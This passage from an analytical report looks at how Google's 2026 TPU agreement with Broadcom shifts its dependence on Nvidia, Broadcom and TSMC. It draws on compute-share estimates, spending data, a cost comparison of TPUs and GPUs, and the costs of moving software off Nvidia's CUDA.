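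Broadcom records most product sales when ownership passes to the buyer in Penang, Malaysia, so it can report revenue from TPUs that then sit for months until a data center is ready. A late data center therefore would not necessarily reduce Broadcom's revenue right away. The delay would affect revenue later, when a customer with uninstalled chips postponed its next order. Broadcom will report its fourth-quarter results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). AI revenue near $21.7 billion would mean that the chips had shipped on schedule, though some might still be waiting for power.

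## How far the agreement reduces Google's reliance on Nvidia and other chipmakers

News reports, such as CRN's *Google-Blackstone New AI TPU Company*, often describe the TPU as Google's way of relying less on Nvidia. This is mostly true of Google's own models and products. It is less true of Google Cloud, which has to offer the chips its customers ask for and, as CRN notes, still uses Nvidia's GPUs. Even where TPUs replace Nvidia's chips, Google still relies on outside chipmakers because it can't make a TPU by itself.

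Google was already doing more than 90% of its training on TPUs when it described the fourth generation in 2023, before the April 2026 agreement. The agreement mainly affects how many TPUs Google can get from about 2027 onward, and therefore how many GPUs it has to buy instead.

### How much of Google's computing runs on TPUs

Alphabet doesn't publish the split between TPUs and GPUs. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, roughly a quarter of the world's total. TPUs provided almost 4 million of that, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The estimates are for the end of 2025. At the other large cloud companies, Nvidia supplied most of the computing, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s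 compute?*

In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI compares chips by dividing each one's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Ironwood's ratio is about 2.3, so a million Ironwood chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. The method ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic speed, and less accurate for work that depends on memory bandwidth, including much of inference.

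The TPU share doesn't depend much on the exact number of TPUs. If Google's GPUs were equal to 1.1 million H100s, TPUs would provide 74% of the total under the low TPU estimate and 80% under the high one. The number of GPUs is also uncertain, but even if Google had 50% more GPUs, TPUs would still provide about 70%.

These are shares of the capacity Google owns, much of which it rents to other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, was using the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s in December 2025, with a range of 1.0 million to 2.5 million. At the middle estimate, DeepMind used just under a third of Google's capacity. The rest ran products such as Search and the systems that choose advertisements, or went to cloud customers.

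There are no public figures for how many GPUs Google and its cloud customers each use. If cloud customers used half of Google's capacity and all of its GPUs, GPUs would provide more than 40% of the cloud's AI computing and none of Google's own. In practice, Google's own models evidently use some GPUs, at least for inference. In July 2026 Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai said, "We are using both TPUs and GPUs mainly for serving our models," as Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. He gave no proportions.

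### What Google still buys from Nvidia

Google's purchases from Nvidia appear to have grown along with the TPU program. Epoch AI's *Methodology* attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data-center revenue to Google, up from about 8% in 2024. The 2025 revenue was around $200 billion, so Google's share would be about $18 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips that year.

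Google therefore probably paid Nvidia more than it paid for TPU chips, even though TPUs supplied most of its computing. But Nvidia's data-center revenue includes network equipment and other server parts, while the TPU figure covers only the chips. Epoch AI thinks Google's total spending on TPU systems and the data centers around them was several times higher.

Epoch AI estimated the 9% share by taking analysts' estimates, most of them from 2024 or early 2025, and adjusting them to match what Nvidia had said about its sales to large cloud companies. It had little basis for separating Google from Amazon and gave both the same share. It considers a share of 5% (about $10 billion) or less unlikely, partly because The Information had reported that Google ordered at least $10 billion worth of racks with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Some of the large cloud companies' Blackwell orders were later delayed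 or cancelled because of overheating. A share of 15% (about $30 billion) also looks unlikely, because it would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta.

Google has a commercial reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips. They are still the most popular with companies that rent AI computing, and a cloud without them would lose customers. In April 2026, three weeks after Broadcom announced the agreement, Pichai said on Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that Nvidia's GPUs were "a core part of our AI accelerator portfolio" and that Google would be among the first to offer Vera Rubin.

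Google may also buy Nvidia GPUs because it can't get enough TPUs. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who claimed that limited TPU supply had forced Google to buy GPUs in large quantities. If so, the agreement could reduce Google's Nvidia purchases by supplying more TPUs, even if cloud customers still want GPUs as much as before.

Google also uses computing capacity that the ownership figures don't include. Epoch AI reported in September that Google was renting capacity from SpaceX, which had acquired the AI company xAI. Epoch AI counts xAI as a large owner of Nvidia chips, so Google was probably renting GPUs. According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Alphabet said such outside capacity would help it serve large customers in the short term, at a high initial cost.

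### Where the capital spending goes

Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled in a year, from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It totaled $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that Alphabet needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. That would bring the 2026 total to between $195 billion and $205 billion, more than twice the 2025 total and above Alphabet's February forecast. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said in April that she expected another significant increase in 2027.

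Ashkenazi also said that about 60% of spending on technical infrastructure in the first quarter went to servers, and 40% to data centers and network equipment. If that split held all year, Alphabet would spend about $120 billion on servers in 2026. Broadcom expected AI revenue of about $58 billion from all of its customers in fiscal 2026. Even if Google bought everything Broadcom sold for AI, about half of its server budget would go to other companies, so the Broadcom agreement covers only a limited part of Google's hardware. Some of the money going to other companies pays for ordinary processors, memory and the assembly of TPU racks rather than GPUs.

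The same is true of Google's long-term contracts. At the end of September Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. These cover chips, servers, electricity and even video rights, and Alphabet doesn't break them down by supplier. Broadcom's customers had firmly committed to pay it $164.6 billion in May. If every dollar of that had come from Google, it would still have been less than a fifth of Alphabet's total. (The two figures are almost five months apart.)

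In the third quarter, Alphabet spent 121% of the cash its businesses generated and sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Alphabet has more reason to care about the price of each chip when it has to raise money for data centers than when it can pay out of spare cash.

### Whether a TPU is cheaper

SemiAnalysis estimated that owning and running an Ironwood TPU cost Google about 44% less than the Nvidia equivalent, but one chip may do less work than the other. If the GPU costs $100 to own and run over some period, the TPU costs $56:

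| Useful work done by the TPU, compared with the GPU | Cost of the same amount of work on TPUs |
|---|---|
| 100% | $56 |
| 80% | $70 |
| 56% | $100 |
| 40% | $140 |

On that estimate, the TPU is cheaper if it does more than 56% of the GPU's useful work. Google can probably get well above that with its own models, since it designs the chips and the models together. A customer whose software suits GPUs could easily get less than 56%, at least at first.

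Much of the saving comes from the difference between the suppliers' profit margins. A hypothetical example uses the estimated margins on Nvidia's GPUs and Broadcom's custom accelerators. It assumes that a TPU and a GPU do the same amount of work and each cost $5,000 to make, including memory and packaging. Each chip uses one kilowatt for five years, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Google also spends $2 billion on its own design and software work, spread over 2 million TPUs.

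| | TPU through Broadcom | GPU from Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to make | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Supplier's gross margin | 62% | 75% |
| Price to Google | $13,200 | $20,000 |
| Google's own engineering | $1,000 | – |
| Electricity for five years | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Total | $17,700 | $23,500 |

The TPU costs about 25% less in this example. The SemiAnalysis estimate of 44% is larger partly because Nvidia also earns a margin on the processors, switches and cables in its servers.

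Three changes would each wipe out the saving:

- **Fewer chips.** If Google bought fewer than about 300,000 TPUs, its own engineering would cost more than $6,800 per chip, and the GPU would be cheaper.
- **Less useful work.** The TPU has to do at least 75% as much as the GPU.
- **A lower price from Nvidia.** If Nvidia cut its price by 29%, to $14,200, the two chips would cost the same. Nvidia would still have a gross margin of about 65%.

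Nvidia could afford the last of these. Epoch AI also assumes that the largest cloud companies already pay less than Nvidia's average customer, which would make Google's saving smaller than in the example. But Google benefits from the TPU even when it buys GPUs, because it can threaten to buy fewer of them.

Electricity is a fairly small part of both totals, but power matters more when a site can't get enough of it. If one chip did the same work as another on 20% less power, that site could do 25% more work, which would be worth much more than the saving on the electricity bill.

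Google's own account of the economics is more favorable. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said in September 2026 that its AI servers paid for themselves in less than two years overall, and that Google's own chips did so in half the time GPUs took. *Google Cloud CEO* (Haranas, 2026) reports the claim without the underlying numbers. The claim is close to what the SemiAnalysis estimate implies, since a TPU that costs 44% less and earns the same amount each year would pay for itself in 44% less time. However, a chip that earns more also pays for itself sooner, so Kurian's figure may partly reflect what Google charges for Gemini rather than what the chips cost.

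The same example gives a rough upper limit on how much Nvidia hardware the agreement could replace. If Google buys about $25 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in 2027, replacing them with GPUs at the example's prices would cost about $38 billion. Added to the estimated $18 billion Google spent with Nvidia in 2025, that would roughly triple its Nvidia bill. The agreement's own effect is a good deal smaller, because without a long-term contract Google would presumably have kept ordering from Broadcom one generation at a time and given MediaTek more work sooner.

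### Code written for Nvidia

Customers outside Google keep asking for GPUs mainly because of software. Since 2007 programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA, a system for writing programs that run on its GPUs. Nvidia and others have built a large collection of fast CUDA routines for common jobs such as multiplying matrices.

Most AI developers describe their models in PyTorch, an open-source Python library that Meta originally developed, instead of writing CUDA themselves. When the program reaches a matrix multiplication, PyTorch calls a routine already written for the chip. On an Nvidia GPU, that is usually a CUDA routine.

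Google mainly uses JAX, its own Python library. JAX records the series of calculations in a model and passes it to a compiler called XLA, which analyzes the whole series to fit it onto the chip and produces a program for the TPU. PyTorch models can also run on TPUs through XLA, and a simple model may need only small changes.

A company with a large system usually has more to do:

1. Its engineers may have written their own CUDA routines for the slowest steps. These don't run on a TPU, so someone has to replace them.
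2. XLA works best when the inputs always have the same size. If the sizes keep changing, the compiler has to produce new programs, so engineers often pad the inputs to a few fixed lengths.
3. The model's dimensions may suit the TPU badly. The matrix unit is 256 cells wide, so a layer with 300 inputs needs two blocks, and more than 40% of the places along that side are empty.
4. The code that divides the model among chips has to suit the TPU's network, in which most chips connect directly to a few neighbors.
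5. The engineers then have to check that the model still gives the same quality of answers, and learn new tools for finding faults.

Nearly all of this is a one-time cost, so it matters less to large buyers. Suppose the move to TPUs takes 20 engineers six months, at $500,000 a year each, for a total of $5 million. If TPUs are 25% cheaper, a company that spends $10 million a year on computing would recover that cost in two years, while one that spends $1 billion a year would recover it in about a week.

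Google's own models don't depend on Nvidia's CUDA software, because Google has written them for TPUs for years. Its JAX framework also runs on Nvidia's GPUs, which may be how Google serves its models on both kinds of chip. Google still depends on CUDA because its cloud customers use it, and a contract with Broadcom can't change their code.

Nvidia "remains the default" in research papers, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026*, an investment firm's count of how often papers name particular AI chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site as of early May 2026. Many of the leading developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while only Google and a few others had used TPUs.

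Both counts probably understate TPU use, because many developers don't name their hardware and Anthropic, the largest known TPU user outside Google, doesn't publish its models for download. The counts are better evidence about researchers and smaller companies, who would also take longest to recover the cost of switching.

### TPUs in other companies' data centers

Until 2026, companies that wanted TPUs generally had to rent them from Google's cloud. On the April earnings call, Pichai said Google would start delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers" for their own data centers. He named Thinking Machines Lab, the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the robot maker Boston Dynamics as TPU customers, but didn't say that any of them was buying the hardware.

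Google made the first deliveries in the second quarter and recorded a small amount of revenue from them. Ashkenazi expected most of the revenue to come in 2027. She didn't name the buyers, according to Ghoshal.

By the third quarter, TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google Cloud, whose revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) also quotes Kurian as saying that Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers. That number includes customers who rent TPUs, and Google didn't say how much of Google Cloud's revenue came from hardware. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but TPU systems waiting for delivery are a likely reason.

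A few buyers and distributors are known:

- **Anthropic** is a major customer for direct sales, according to 정 (2026), in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다*. These sales are in addition to the TPUs it gets through Broadcom.
- **Crux AI**, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, has a $16.8 billion contract with Google.
- **Oracle** has agreed to offer TPU systems to its own cloud customers.

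Crux AI appears to be the company that Google set up with the investment firm Blackstone. *Blackstone Announces Joint Venture with Google to Create New TPU Cloud* (StorageNewsletter, 2026) says Blackstone would initially invest $5 billion and the company would have 500 megawatts of capacity running in 2027. If the $16.8 billion contract pays for those 500 megawatts, the price is about $34 billion per gigawatt, close to the $35 billion that Apollo provided for Anthropic's first gigawatt. Broadcom gets roughly $12 billion per gigawatt for its chips, so the remaining $22 billion or so would have to cover the host computers, racks, optical switches and software, as well as Google's profit.

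The Next Web's *Blackstone takes the majority position in Google’s new TPU cloud* calls Google's venture with Blackstone the most credible competitor yet to the specialist clouds built on Nvidia's chips. It may be, but Google owns part of the venture, so their contract is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unrelated company would be, and the venture still has to find its own customers.

Morgan Stanley expects Google's direct TPU sales to reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. The 2027 forecast equals about two thirds of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue, which is a lot for a business that made its first deliveries in spring 2026. At $34 billion per gigawatt, it would require about 2.5 gigawatts of TPUs. That seems possible given Anthropic's plans alone, if Google rather than Broadcom records enough of those sales.

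Selling TPUs could reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia in the long run. Once a company adapts its software to TPUs, Google Cloud can serve it without buying GPUs. Higher volume also spreads the engineering cost over more chips. Pichai said in April that outside sales give Google economies of scale and help it invest in the next generation.

In the short run, selling TPUs to other companies could increase Google's reliance on Nvidia and other chipmakers. Google was short of computing throughout 2026, and a TPU in somebody else's data center can't run Gemini. Pichai said in April that Google Cloud would have earned more if it had been able to meet demand. In July he said Google's first priority was keeping enough capacity to develop its most advanced models. Google was selling TPUs while it bought GPUs and rented capacity from SpaceX. This can still make business sense, because a large customer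 may be worth more to Google than the extra cost of replacing the chips. But it suggests that having as much computing as possible to use and sell matters more to Google than avoiding Nvidia.

### Dependence on Broadcom instead

When Google replaces a GPU with a TPU from Broadcom, it still buys the chip from another company. In the invented example, Google saves $5,800 by choosing the TPU, but Broadcom makes a gross profit of $8,200 on it. If Google could do Broadcom's work itself cheaply and without delay, it would save more than it did by switching from Nvidia. Broadcom's margin may not fall much while chips are scarce. Google presumably also has to spend what it promised, even if it later finds a better supplier.

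Google may also become less important to Broadcom, which expects Anthropic to overtake Google as a customer in 2027. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compete with Google in AI, and their Broadcom chips need the same scarce wafers and packaging as Google's TPUs. The supply agreement should give Google some protection in a shortage, though its terms are not public.

Google used to keep nearly all of its TPUs for itself, and selling them to others adds to the risk. A late delivery from Broadcom could now make Google late on contracts with Crux AI and other buyers, as well as delay its own plans. Ashkenazi has warned that TPU hardware revenue will vary from quarter to quarter with the timing of shipments.

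Google owns the TPU's architecture and the software that runs on it. If it gave the next TPU to a different design partner, cloud customers would probably need to change very little code, because the XLA compiler produces programs for Google's architecture whichever company did the physical design. Thousands of those customers would have to change their code if Google stopped using Nvidia's GPUs. Google also can't take the design of an Nvidia GPU to MediaTek and ask for a lower price, but it has already given MediaTek part of the TPU 8t, and Marvell has a contract for chips that work alongside TPUs.

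This argument is strong for the long term but weaker for any particular year, because changing partners in the middle of a chip generation is slow and MediaTek had not shown by late 2026 that it could deliver TPUs in Broadcom's volumes. Until around 2028, Google probably depends on Broadcom about as much as it would on any sole supplier of the same chips, but after that it should have real alternatives.

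Owning the TPU architecture does much less to reduce Google's reliance on chip manufacturers. TSMC makes the wafers for both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and both need high-bandwidth memory from the same few companies. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Google couldn't replace the missing TPUs with GPUs, because Nvidia would be short of them too. In an ordinary shortage, Google competes with other cloud companies for Nvidia's GPUs, but for TPUs it relies on Broadcom to compete with Nvidia for TSMC's output.

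| What Google depends on | Effect of the agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, for Google's own models | Lowers it | Google's software already runs on TPUs, so more TPUs can directly replace GPUs |
| Nvidia, for cloud customers | Changes it little | Customers choose GPUs because of their own software |
| TSMC, for wafers and packaging | Leaves it alone | TSMC makes both kinds of chip |
| Memory makers | Leaves it alone | Both kinds of chip need high-bandwidth memory |
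| Broadcom, for developing TPUs | Deepens it for several years | Google has promised to spend a large amount |
| Broadcom, for network parts | Deepens it until as late as 2031 | Google needs these parts even for racks of other companies' TPUs |

To depend less on TSMC, Google would have to use other factories, such as Intel's for packaging and Samsung's for wafers. Its reported plans to do so are unconfirmed, and Broadcom did not include them in its disclosures about the agreement.
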